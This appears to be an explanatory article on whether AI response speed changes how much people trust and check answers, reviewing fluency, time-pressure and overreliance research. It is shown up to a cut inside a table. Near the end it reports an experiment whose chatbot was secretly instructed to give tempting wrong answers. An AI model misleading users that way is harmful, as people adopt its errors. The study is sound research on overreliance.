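# Does response speed change how much people trust and check AI answers?

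## What do response speed, trust and scrutiny mean, and how fast does AI answer?

Response speed is how quickly an AI system answers a request. Engineers have mostly treated it as a matter of comfort and cost, since users dislike waiting and faster hardware is expensive. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction study whether the timing of an answer changes what people do with it. A chatbot that replies at once, or a voice assistant that starts talking as the question ends, might seem more reliable than it is, or leave people no time to form their own view. The short wait might also lead more people to ask a second question.

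The issue matters in practice because people now take advice on health, law and programming from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and these models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a model had invented. The lawyers could have looked the cases up, and experiments on response speed try to find out whether a slower answer makes people more likely to do that kind of checking. "Speed" and "trust" each cover several different things in this research, so two studies can seem to disagree when they have measured different ones.

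### Four kinds of time

Response latency is the time between the end of a user's request and the start of the system's answer. For a language model, researchers usually measure it as time to first token, where a token is a word or part of one. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) measures the time from when the user submits a prompt to when the first token appears on the screen. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes the time spent uploading the request, queueing, processing the input, producing the first token and sending it back over the network.

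Delivery rate is how fast the answer appears, or how fast a voice speaks it, once it has begun. Tan and colleagues gave 240 people a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a latency of 2, 9 or 20 seconds and a delivery rate of 25 tokens a second for everyone. At that rate, a 500-token answer takes 20 seconds to appear, so someone in the 2-second group would have the full answer after 22 seconds and someone in the 20-second group after 40. Making the latency ten times as long would therefore less than double the total time.

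The user's thinking time is how long a person spends judging the answer before acting on it. An outside deadline is a limit set by someone else, such as an experimenter, an employer or a queue of patients. Neither depends directly on the machine. A doctor who gets an instant answer can still think about it for ten minutes if no patients are waiting. A wait before the answer is not necessarily thinking time, because some people will spend it working on the problem and others looking at their phones.

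An experiment that gives people ten seconds to decide tests the effect of a deadline. Its results apply to fast AI only if fast answers also lead people to decide sooner, which needs separate evidence.

### Trust, reliance and verification

Trust is a person's belief that a system's answers are good, and researchers usually measure it by asking for ratings. Reliance is acting on an answer, and researchers measure it by watching what people do. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behavior, not a feeling. They also warn that trust and reliance are not linearly related, because people use a system for other reasons too, such as saving time or reducing their workload. For example, a tired person may paste in an assistant's answer despite having little trust in it.

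Verification means checking an answer against another source or redoing the work. It is one part of scrutiny, which also includes thinking the answer through. A person can rate a system highly and still verify everything it produces. A person can also follow nearly all of a system's answers because they have checked them, so high reliance alone does not show carelessness.

Specialists sometimes combine reliance and verification in a single concept. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models sort 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and defined overreliance for that purpose as relying on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. That definition works for a collection of failures, but in an experiment it would also include people who followed a correct answer without checking it, even though they made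 no error.

Overreliance is following an AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting the answer when it is right. Discrimination is the share of right answers a person follows minus the share of wrong answers they follow.

Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A user follows 76 of the 80 right answers (95%) and 16 of the 20 wrong ones (80%). Overreliance is then 80%, underreliance is 5%, and discrimination is 15 points (95 minus 80). Discrimination would be zero for a user who followed every answer or none.

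An interface change that reduces overreliance is an improvement only if people don't also reject too many of the AI's correct answers. The table compares two such changes. The questions are all yes-or-no to keep the arithmetic simple, so rejecting the AI's answer always means giving the opposite one.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discrimination | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
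| Before the change | 76 of 80 (95%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 15 points | 80 of 100 |
| Both rates fall by 20 points | 60 of 80 (75%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 15 points | 68 of 100 |
| Only overreliance falls | 76 of 80 (95%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 55 points | 88 of 100 |

The user starts with 80 correct answers, the same number they would get by copying the AI every time. When both rates fall by 20 points, overreliance drops from 80% to 60%, which would look like progress in a study that reported only that figure. But the user has become more distrustful without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and ends up with 12 fewer correct answers. The result improves only in the bottom row, where the user rejects more of the wrong answers and keeps the right ones.

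General distrust can still be worthwhile when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and distrust lowers the rates at which people follow its right and wrong answers by the same number of percentage points. People then reject four more right answers for every additional wrong one they avoid. This is worthwhile if following a wrong answer does more than four times the harm of rejecting a right one, as it might with a drug dose.

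### Four ways speed could matter

One possibility is that speed affects trust through processing fluency, psychologists' term for how easy information feels to take in. If people treat that ease as a sign of truth, they may find an answer more believable when it arrives without a break than when the same answer follows a gap. Speed would then raise trust, and perhaps reliance, whether the answer is right or wrong.

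Fast answers could also reduce deliberation, the slow, effortful reasoning that can correct a first impression. An instant answer appears before users have worked out their own, so they are tempted to judge whether it looks right and move on. Ibrahim and colleagues note that when a task demands more time and mental capacity than people have, they may default to the model's output without proper verification. If fast answers add to that tendency, overreliance should rise and discrimination should fall.

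People may treat the wait itself as a cue to quality. They often use an effort heuristic, judging a thing by how much work seems to have gone into it, and a pause can look like work. Tan and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, report that users interpret a long wait as deliberation when they expect the task to be complex, and as failure when they expect speed. A longer wait could therefore raise or lower people's ratings, possibly without changing their behavior.

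Finally, faster responses make it easier to ask again. Miller (1968), in *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions*, predicted that people without fast systems would leave many inquiries unmade and many promising alternatives unexamined, and called this a testable hypothesis. If so, a fast assistant should increase scrutiny by encouraging follow-up questions and comparisons. But asking the same model again is a weaker check than looking at an independent source, and the easier it becomes, the less reason people may see to go elsewhere.

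These effects can work against each other. If a chatbot takes ten seconds to answer instead of one, users have longer to think before they see the answer, which might reduce overreliance. But they may also take the delay as a sign of care and trust the answer more, and they will probably ask fewer follow-up questions. Theory alone can't predict the net effect. If an experiment finds no change in average reliance, latency may be irrelevant, or two effects of similar size may have cancelled out. Studies that record ratings, decisions and checking separately are more likely to distinguish these two cases.

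### How long people expect to wait

The classic figures for software response times come from Miller's paper, written at IBM when people worked at terminals connected to a shared computer. Miller thought arguments over the acceptable delay were unproductive because they skipped the question "Response time to what?", and considered seventeen kinds of response separately. A key should give some sign within 0.1 seconds that it has moved. The system should acknowledge a routine request within two seconds. Loading programs and data could take 15 seconds, or up to a minute if necessary, because users would spend the time arranging their notes.

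The two-second figure became a general rule, but later summaries tend to omit Miller's exception, which allowed longer delays only after a closure. Closure is the psychologists' term for the sense of completing a step, such as finding a number in the phone book before dialing it. Miller held that people divide their work into clumps that each end in closure. Within a clump, they must keep the goal and the details in short-term memory, and waiting makes them lose track of both. A system that always took ten seconds would interrupt the continuous thought that hard problems need. Miller also expected efficiency to fall in sudden drops instead of a straight line, so for some tasks ten seconds may be no better than a minute, because the user is already thinking about something else.

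Jakob Nielsen, a usability specialist, gave designers a shorter list of three limits in 1993. *Response Times* (2017) quotes him as saying that about 0.1 seconds is the limit for feeling that a system reacts instantaneously, and about one second is the limit for an uninterrupted flow of thought. The third limit is 10 seconds, after which attention drifts, according to Tan and colleagues' summary.

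These numbers rest on less research than their fame suggests. Miller called the estimates "best calculated guesses" and asked for studies to verify them. A writer for the Web Performance Calendar, a yearly collection of articles on website speed, looked for the science behind them and found that the literature kept leading back to Miller and to Nielsen, who had largely restated Miller. Forch and colleagues tested the shortest limit in a laboratory in 2017 and found that people began to notice a delay in the response to a mouse at between 34 and 137 milliseconds, with a mean of 65. Another contributor to the Web Performance Calendar thought this supported the old 0.1-second figure more than it undermined it. The limits seem usable as rough orders of magnitude, but they concern when people notice a delay and when they lose their train of thought. Nobody derived them by studying whether people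 believe a faster answer more.

People reply much faster in conversation. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, compared ten languages and found that speakers of all of them avoid talking over each other and keep the silence between turns short. The average gap in each language fell within about a quarter of a second of the overall mean. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports that mean as 208 milliseconds, based on the study's video recordings of people answering yes-or-no questions. Japanese speakers were fastest, averaging 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers were slowest, at 469. Finding and encoding a word takes upwards of 600 milliseconds, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, so people must start planning what to say while the other person is still talking.

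The figure of 200 milliseconds is typical, but measurements vary considerably. Averages for English alone range from 236 to 480 milliseconds in the studies that Levinson and Torreira list in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, partly because the researchers coded gaps differently. *Human turn-taking development* describes a later study of 24 languages that found a figure of 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average of 0.75 seconds between question and answer in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of Australia. Still, a gap of a second or more is long compared with most recorded conversation, and listeners tend to take it as meaningful.

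### How fast AI answers now

Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI systems, publishes waiting times for most of the leading models. For text, it reports time to first answer token, which includes any time a model spends reasoning before the answer begins, according to its *Comparison of Models*. For voice, it reports time to first audio. The text figures in the table come from the company's *LLM Leaderboard* and its pages on *Claude Fable 5.1* and *GPT-6 Astra*, and the voice figures come from its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, all as of late 2026. Newer versions of Fable and Astra came out in November.

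| System | Medium | Seconds until the answer begins |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | voice | 0.39 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | voice | 0.81 |
| GPT-Live-1 | voice | 1.24 to 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | text | 1.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low effort | text | 2.27 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | text | 3.07 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort (default) | text | 5.91 |
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | voice | 8.83 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | text | 36.70 |
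| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | text | 200.35 |

Quick text models start answering at around Miller's two seconds, but the five highest-scoring entries on the text leaderboard take between 60 and 337 seconds. These are reasoning models, which generate extensive intermediate working, one token at a time, before they answer. At 50 tokens a second, 2,000 tokens of working take 40 seconds. Once the answer starts, it comes quickly. Fable 5.1 averages 55 to 69 tokens a second depending on the setting, which is more than twice the rate in Tan and colleagues' experiment and well above reading speed.

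Voice systems are faster, partly because of their design. In what Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* calls a cascaded system, one program transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply, and a third program turns the reply into sound. Each stage needs output from the one before it, so the delays add up. A speech-to-speech model avoids these hand-offs by taking in audio and producing audio itself. This helps only if the model doesn't also reason at length before it speaks, as StepAudio 3 Realtime's 8.83 seconds suggest.

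Choosing a faster voice model now means giving up less quality than it did earlier in the year. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced its index of voice models in June, the leader, GPT-Realtime-2 at its high setting, took 2.33 seconds to start speaking. Phonic 1.1, which had the top score late in the year, takes 0.80 seconds. Gemini 4 Live takes 0.39 seconds, which is shorter than the average pause before a Danish speaker answers a yes-or-no question. Artificial Analysis measured Gemini's time on logic and counting puzzles.

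Some AI responses seem faster than they are because of how they are presented. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* describes how GPT-Realtime-2 can open with a phrase such as "let me check that" while it works on the request. The user hears a voice almost at once but waits just as long for the information. Studies of voice assistants need to specify whether they timed the first speech or the arrival of the information.

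Within one model, a longer wait can indicate a better answer. GPT-6 Astra scores 43 on Artificial Analysis' general index at low effort, 52 at medium, 55 at high and 57 at maximum, so users who take its longer pauses as a sign of more careful work are right on average, though going from high to maximum takes nearly three extra minutes. Across models, the wait is a poor guide to accuracy. On the same set of spoken puzzles, Raon SpeechChat starts in 0.04 seconds and gets 57.5% right, Gemini 4 Live starts in 0.39 seconds and gets 98.3%, and StepAudio 3 Realtime takes 8.83 seconds and gets 99.7%. A long wait can also occur without any reasoning. Epoch AI switched reasoning off in OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, sent it prompts of different lengths and asked for the single word "OK". The first token took 1.3 seconds with about 50,000 tokens of input and 17.4 seconds with about 850,000.

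## Does an answer feel truer because it arrives at once?

Processing fluency, or how easy something feels to take in, has many sources besides speed. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list strong contrast between print and background, readable handwriting and fonts, clear sound, and a familiar accent. People tend to believe easily processed statements slightly more, even though none of these features makes a statement more likely to be true. If a fast answer also feels easier to process than a slow one, people might believe it slightly more too.

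### Why people mistake ease for truth

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, gave 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" and asked whether each was true. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stand out on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often.

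The effect was small, with a Cohen's d of 0.13. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.13 means that a random score from the group with the higher average is higher than a random score from the other group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

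Repetition has a larger effect on how true a statement seems. In the usual experiment, people read some statements, often as part of a quiz, and minutes or weeks later judge whether statements are true (Mikell and Powell, 2025, *Illusory implications*). On average, they rate the ones they have already seen as truer. Dechêne and colleagues combined 70 studies in 2010 and found a d of 0.49, or about 64% on the same scale. The most common explanation is that a statement is easier to read the second time, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Rushing people doesn't seem to strengthen the effect, since *Judging fast and slow* (2021) found no increase under time pressure.

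Relying on ease to judge truth can be reasonable, because a statement that feels familiar has probably been said before, and people mostly try to say true things. Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues (2021) found in *Truth feels easy* that ease not only makes information seem true, but knowing that information is true also makes it feel easier to process. If truth and ease go together in everyday life, people can learn to use one as a sign of the other. But treating speed as a good sign would mislead them about a reasoning model such as GPT-6 Astra, which does better at its slower settings.

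The repetition effect is probably a poor guide to the effect of speed, because repetition gives people information as well as making a statement easier to process. In three experiments with 1,020 people, Mikell and Powell found that reading one statement changed how true people thought its logical implications were. For example, one statement said that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. Anyone who accepted it would have a reason to doubt that the shuttle Columbia disintegrated in 2003, even though reading the first claim doesn't make the second harder to read. Mikell and Powell also describe an experiment by Unkelbach and Rom in which people responded faster to contradictions of earlier statements than to new statements, but still rated the contradictions as less true. A shorter wait adds no information, so the 0.13 for print color is likely a better guide to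 the effect of speed than the 0.49 for repetition.

The effect of ease also seems to depend on contrast. Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015) found that related photos made claims seem truer when the same person also judged claims without photos, but not when each person saw only one kind. Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, also regard relative fluency as crucial. If speed works the same way, people who always use an assistant that replies within half a second may not find its answers unusually easy, because they have nothing slower to compare them with. Switching from a slow assistant to a fast one would be more likely to have an effect, though perhaps only for a while. *The Trajectory of Truth* suggests that people may also discount ease when its source is obvious, and the speed of a reply is fairly obvious.

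### Solutions that appear a fraction of a second sooner

In a 2010 paper, *Immediate truth*, Sascha Topolinski and Rolf Reber gave people an anagram or a math problem, then showed a proposed solution and asked whether it was correct. They varied the delay before the solution appeared by fractions of a second. People found solutions more truthful when they appeared sooner, according to Webb, Laukkonen and colleagues in *Moment of (Perceived) Truth*.

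Of the experiments on fluency, this one comes closest to varying an AI system's response latency. Print color and repetition create other kinds of ease, and applying those results to waiting takes an extra assumption. The gaps were also so short that people could make little progress on the problem themselves, so their own work probably didn't compete more with the later solutions. In *Gaining Insight Into the "Aha" Experience*, Topolinski and Reber suggest that when a solution appears suddenly, a problem that was hard to process a moment ago becomes surprisingly easy. They think this gain in fluency feels good and makes the solution seem right.

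Whether this effect does harm depends on how often the system is right. Suppose instant delivery makes people five percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. With an AI that gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, they would accept four more right answers and one more wrong one. Overreliance would rise and discrimination would stay the same, but people would end up with three more correct answers. With an AI that got only 20 of the 100 right, the same shift would leave them with three fewer. Instant answers are most dangerous on questions the system usually gets wrong, and users often can't tell which those are.

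### Claims that come with a flash of insight

An "aha" moment is a stronger version of the same experience. A solution appears suddenly, and it feels right. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, tested whether an aha from solving a puzzle can make a claim seem truer, even when the puzzle provides no evidence for it. People saw an incomplete claim such as "Free will is a powerful ____" above a scrambled version of the missing word, "oinliusl", and had 15 seconds to unscramble it. They then saw the whole claim, rated its truth from 1 to 12, and reported whether they had felt an aha. All 15 claims were about worldviews and impossible to prove, so nobody could have looked up the right answer.

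People rated claims as truer when they had solved the anagram (an average of 7.06) than when they had not (6.45), a d of 0.16. The difference was larger between claims that came with an aha moment (7.21) and claims that did not (6.35), a d of 0.23. Laukkonen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second sample of 1,500 people and found very similar effect sizes, 0.13 and 0.25.

A second experiment, with 1,564 people, added a ten-second delay. The table gives the average truth rating in each of its four groups.

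| When people solved the anagram | Average truth rating (1 to 12) |
|---|---|
| With the incomplete claim on screen, just before rating it | 6.94 |
| On its own, ten seconds before seeing the claim | 5.98 |
| After rating a different claim | 5.97 |
| After rating all the claims | 5.90 |

With the delay, ratings were about as low as when people solved the anagrams afterwards. The aha effect also almost vanished: d was 0.23 in the first group and 0.03 in the delay group. Dougal and Schooler had found a similar effect on memory in *Discovery Misattribution*. People who had just solved an anagram were more likely to think they had seen the word earlier, and a delay before the memory test weakened this illusion.

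The delay group waited before rating the claim, but they also unscrambled the word with no claim in view, so the result doesn't establish that the feeling wears off within ten seconds or that a short wait would protect people from it. In the first group, people who already thought free will was an illusion may have found the missing word more easily, felt an aha, and then rated the claim as true because of that prior belief. Hiding the claim would remove that advantage even without a wait. Laukkonen and colleagues found that the most widely believed claims didn't produce more ahas, but an individual's own beliefs could still have made some words easier to find. A better test would show everyone the claim and the anagram together and make only some people wait before rating.

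Laukkonen and colleagues also doubt that fluency explains their results. Even among correctly solved anagrams, claims got higher truth ratings when the solution came with an aha. People who had to unscramble a word also rated claims as truer than people who simply read them (6.62 against 5.75 in the first sample), although an anagram makes a sentence harder to process. That second comparison is shaky because Laukkonen and colleagues excluded anyone who solved no anagrams or never felt an aha, which left 443 people in the anagram group and 807 in the reading group. Still, insight may be a separate cue to truth rather than an intense form of fluency.

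AI users usually receive a solution instead of finding one, so they may seldom feel this kind of insight. But *How Difficult Was It?* reports that people sometimes had an aha moment when shown a solution, and were then less likely to call the problem difficult than they were for equally hard problems without one. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer and thinks "of course" might therefore underestimate how hard the question was and see less need to check. The experiment measured only how difficult people judged the problems to be, so the effect on checking is a guess.

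### Harder to read, but no better thought through

If ease makes people less critical, difficulty might make them more careful. Alter and colleagues tested this in 2007 with the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short math problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5. Twenty Princeton students who read the problems in normal type solved 1.90 of the three on average, while twenty who read them in hard-to-read type solved 2.45. Alter and colleagues believed the second group mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems, and so thought harder. The result became famous, and Daniel Kahneman included it in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

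Later experiments have not confirmed that hard-to-read type improves scores. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering 7,367 people in total. People averaged 1.43 correct answers in normal type and 1.42 in hard-to-read type. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of hard-to-read type ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more. None of the 16 repeats found a significant benefit.

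Meyer and colleagues also found that the original result came entirely from one problem, about machines making widgets. Sixteen of the 20 students who read it in the hard-to-read type solved it, compared with only 4 of the 20 who read it in normal type. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students solved it, so the students with normal type had probably done unusually badly.

Alter and two colleagues later suggested that only people of high ability benefit, because they gain more from extra thought. But Meyer and colleagues found no benefit in four samples from Yale, or among 2,145 people who solved all three problems once told that the tempting answers were wrong. These people were able to find the answers, yet before the hints they averaged 2.46 in normal type and 2.45 in hard-to-read type. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve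 math and non-math problems*, also found no benefit, regardless of how good people were with numbers.

There is still evidence for a few smaller effects. People took slightly longer on hard-to-read problems (53 seconds versus 50), but they may have spent the extra time just making out the words. Several research groups have found that hard-to-read type improves memory, while others have not, and Meyer and colleagues think the evidence leans towards a benefit. They also replicated an effect on football bets, but it was tiny and disappeared when they phrased the question differently.

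These results count against the idea that making an AI system less pleasant to use will automatically make people think. They also show that taking longer to respond is weak evidence that someone reasoned better, which matters for any study that uses time on a task to measure scrutiny. The results are less informative about waiting, because a ten-second wait gives users time that some will spend working out their own answer, whereas hard-to-read type demands effort without giving them extra time to think.

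### A person's own quick answer and a machine's

Slow answering might prompt more thought, although slow reading doesn't seem to. The psychologist Valerie Thompson uses the term "feeling of rightness" for the sense that the first answer to come to mind is correct. In a typical experiment, people give that first answer, rate how right it feels, and then reconsider it for as long as they like. Faster answers tend to feel more right, and the more right an answer feels, the less time people spend reconsidering it and the less often they change it. Thompson and colleagues reported this link between speed and rightness in a 2013 paper, where they also found no benefit from hard-to-read type.

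People have some reason to trust answers they reach quickly. Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, found that correct solutions took people 36 seconds on average and wrong ones 42. Correct solutions also got higher aha ratings on average, but the aha feeling is far from reliable, since 417 of 1,124 wrong solutions (37%) were rated above the average for correct ones.

A fast answer from a machine may not produce the same feeling, because the two kinds of speed have different causes. People think of an answer quickly partly because they know the subject well or have met the problem before. A machine's latency depends on its settings, server load and prompt length, none of which reflects what the user knows. The people in Thompson's experiments also produced their own answer first, while someone who gets an instant reply from a chatbot may not have produced one yet.

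The machine's answer could still produce a feeling of rightness. A user might glance at a confident paragraph, find that it fits what they vaguely remember, and feel sure at once. In that case, the speed that matters is that of the user's own reaction, which probably depends more on clear writing and familiar ideas than on the machine's delay. A well-written answer could then go unexamined as easily after a ten-second wait as after none. To test whether the delay contributes anything, an experimenter would need to vary only the delay, then measure how right the answer felt and how long people spent reconsidering it.

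### From milliseconds to seconds

The delays in *Immediate truth* are similar in size to the differences in response time between current voice systems. For example, Gemini 4 Live starts speaking about 0.4 seconds sooner than Grok Voice 3.0. The effect could plausibly carry over to a one-word reply, such as "yes" to a question about whether two medicines are safe together. It seems less likely to matter for long answers. Topolinski and Reber's participants judged a short solution, but a spoken explanation may last 20 seconds, and a 0.4-second head start is small by comparison. Users can also judge an answer by its wording, the voice and what they already think of the assistant. A fair guess is that replying in half a second instead of one second makes an answer very slightly more believable, by no more than the 0.13 that Reber and Schwarz found for print color.

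The experiments on print color, solution timing and anagrams asked people how true or correct something seemed, but none recorded whether they would act on it or look it up. Mikell and Powell argue that a feeling of ease can raise a truth rating without changing what a person believes, and that in that case the feeling is less likely to affect decisions in new situations. If that applies to response speed, users could rate a fast answer as truer without it having much influence on what they do next.

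Laboratory work on fluency offers almost no guidance on waits of around ten seconds. Nobody has shown that the effect grows linearly with the delay, so multiplying a result for fractions of a second by 20 or 50 would be a mistake. Laukkonen and colleagues used a ten-second pause, but their participants were recovering from an insight of their own, not waiting for somebody else's answer. In ten seconds, users can also start solving the problem, lose their train of thought, or wonder how hard the machine is working, and any of these could easily outweigh a small difference in fluency.

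## Do people accept more errors when they have less time to think?

Psychologists often divide thinking into fast, effortless intuition and slow deliberation. In a common version of this dual-process theory, people first reach an answer by intuition, then deliberate and correct it only if they notice a conflict or feel unsure. People with less time should therefore correct fewer of their first impressions. If people also tend at first to believe what they read, those in a hurry should accept more of an AI's errors.

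### Believing first and doubting later

Descartes thought that people can understand an idea without accepting or rejecting it, then decide whether it is true. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea already involves accepting it, and that people reject false ideas only afterwards, with extra effort. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares Spinoza's view of the mind to a library that labels only its fiction. This saves work, but the librarian will mistake a new novel for fact until somebody reads and labels it.

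The two theories predict the same final judgment if people have time to finish thinking, so Gilbert and colleagues interrupted people's thinking. Thirty-five students at the University of Texas read statements about nonsense words that were presented as Hopi, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The word "true" or "false" then appeared. On some trials a tone sounded 0.75 seconds later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. If Spinoza was right, the interruption should make students remember some false statements as true, without harming their memory of the true ones.

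The results fitted that prediction. In a later test, students correctly identified 58% of the true statements when the tone had interrupted them and 55% when it had not. Interruption reduced the share of false statements they correctly identified from 55% to 35%, and increased the share they remembered as true from 21% to 33%. Each student had only two interrupted statements of each kind, so the percentages are imprecise.

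In a second experiment, 20 students watched videos of smiling men and learned which smiles were sincere. Interruption reduced correct memory for the insincere smiles from 65% to 35% but did not reduce it for the sincere ones. The students did no better when they were told a smile was fake before they saw it, so a warning didn't let them disbelieve the smile from the start. In a third experiment, students read statements about an imaginary animal called a glark. They correctly judged 75.5% of the false statements they had sped through a few seconds earlier, compared with 83.1% of the false statements they hadn't just read.

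In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert and two colleagues went on to test whether such mistakes affect decisions. People read crime reports in which red text marked false statements, and some had to search for a digit at the same time. These distracted readers recommended prison sentences almost twice as long when the false statements made the crime seem worse as when they excused it. The other readers recommended 7.03 years when the statements made it seem worse and 6.03 years when they excused it. Another experiment used time pressure instead of distraction and asked readers for their opinions of a college student. Rushed readers also believed the false information and used it in their judgments.

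### When people doubt at once

The students in the vocabulary experiment knew nothing about twyrins, so they had no reason of their own to doubt the statements. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann ran a version with claims that people already had views about, such as "Soft soap is edible". Peters (2017) reports in *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief* that distraction did not make people accept the false claims when they had strong background knowledge.

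Richter and colleagues also found signs that people can reject false statements within a fraction of a second. They showed people sentences one word at a time and asked whether the last word was spelled correctly. People were slower and less accurate at confirming a correct spelling when the word made the sentence false. Nobody had asked them to consider whether the sentences were true, and they had almost no time to do so. This makes it hard to argue that disbelief always takes a separate, effortful step.

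Peters adds that experiments with distraction can't show what people do without it. People might stay neutral about a claim while they have attention to spare and accept it only when overloaded. A 2005 experiment by Hasson and colleagues suggests that people can stay neutral. After reading that a man thinks things turn out for the best, people recognized the word "optimist" faster if they knew the statement was true than if they hadn't been told whether it was true or false. If they automatically believed everything they read, they should have been equally fast in both cases.

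Plausibility also affects which errors people make. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated the vocabulary experiment with claims about the real world in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*. People mistook false claims for true ones more often than the reverse when the claims were plausible, but did the opposite when they were implausible. Guessing might account for some of this, and Ford and Nadarevic (2025) try to separate guessing from memory in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*.

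Researchers still disagree about Spinoza's view that people believe everything they understand. The review *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way in the Battle With Disinformation* argues that people often reject false information spontaneously. *Belief* defends Spinoza's view, partly because people draw further conclusions from claims they accepted while distracted. Spinoza's view looks very doubtful, but there is better support for the weaker claim that people who are busy or rushed tend to accept plausible statements on subjects they know little about.

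People often ask chatbots about unfamiliar subjects. A user who asks about a medicine they don't know is more like a student reading about twyrins than like someone considering whether to eat soap. But Gilbert's students only had to remember which statements had been labeled false, whereas a chatbot's errors aren't labeled. Extra time therefore helps a chatbot user only if they know enough to spot the error or use the time to look it up.

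### Recalling a fact and working out an answer

Time pressure doesn't always make people more gullible. Experiments published in 2021, with 317 people at the University of Mannheim, found that it had no effect on how much repetition made statements seem true. Some participants had to call each statement true or false within a second or less, while others had as long as they liked. Repetition made statements seem truer by 0.45 standard deviations with a deadline and 0.54 without one, a difference small enough to be chance. A statistical comparison came out about 16 to 1 in favor of time pressure not strengthening the effect of repetition.

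Rushed participants were also about as good as unrushed ones at telling true statements from false ones, even though participants could use what they knew to judge many of the statements in two of the experiments. In one experiment, rushed participants called slightly more statements true overall (56% against 52%), as Spinoza might have expected, but they didn't in the other two.

One explanation is that recalling a fact takes very little time. Extra time doesn't help people who already know that a day has 24 hours, or people who have no idea how long a wombat takes to digest a meal. The countdown also began only after people had read or heard the whole statement, which took around three or four seconds, so they could have already decided by then. Time should matter more when people can correct a wrong first impression by reasoning.

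More time to think may help people spot false news headlines, since a reader can often work out that a story is unlikely. In 2020, Bago, Rand and Pennycook asked 1,635 people to judge headlines under time pressure while keeping something else in memory, then let them reconsider without constraints. After reconsidering, people believed false headlines less and true headlines about as much as before. Another group, who answered only once and without constraints, also believed false headlines less than the rushed participants did at first, so the improvement didn't come merely from asking twice.

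The experiment combined a deadline with a memory task, so we can't tell how much harm the deadline did by itself. Participants also had to judge whether the headlines were accurate. Someone who scrolls past a headline, or who wants a chatbot to finish a tedious job, may have just as much time but never consider accuracy.

In a 2020 online experiment, Lisa Fazio asked some participants to explain why a headline was true or false before they said how likely they were to share it. They were less willing than a control group to share false headlines, and equally willing to share true ones. The experiment measured intentions to share, which can differ from belief. Explaining the headline also gave participants more time to think, so the benefit may have come from the explaining and not from the extra time. Experiments in which an interface makes people wait without giving them a task can separate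 the two effects.

### Trick problems and a rigged chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied time pressure and motivation in people using an AI assistant. They ran three experiments with seven bat-and-ball-type problems, which each have a tempting wrong answer. A chatbot built on GPT-4o appeared next to each problem, and participants could consult it as much as they wanted or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, each with a short explanation.

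The first experiment had no time limit. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened it on slightly more than half of the problems. People with access were more confident overall than people without it (77% against 65%), and those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

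Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer without critically evaluating it. But the numbers don't measure how much thought people gave the wrong answers they followed. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones that people tend to reach by themselves. More than half of the answers from people without a chatbot were wrong, and many of those were presumably the same mistakes. Someone who already thinks the ball costs 10 cents, and then gets that answer from the chatbot, counts as following it even though it didn't change their mind. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore a better measure of the harm than the share of wrong answers people followed.

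The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants 30 seconds per problem and the rest unlimited time. The third had no time limit but offered some of its 450 participants pay and feedback. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot once they had opened it, and the resulting discrimination.

| Experiment and condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discrimination |
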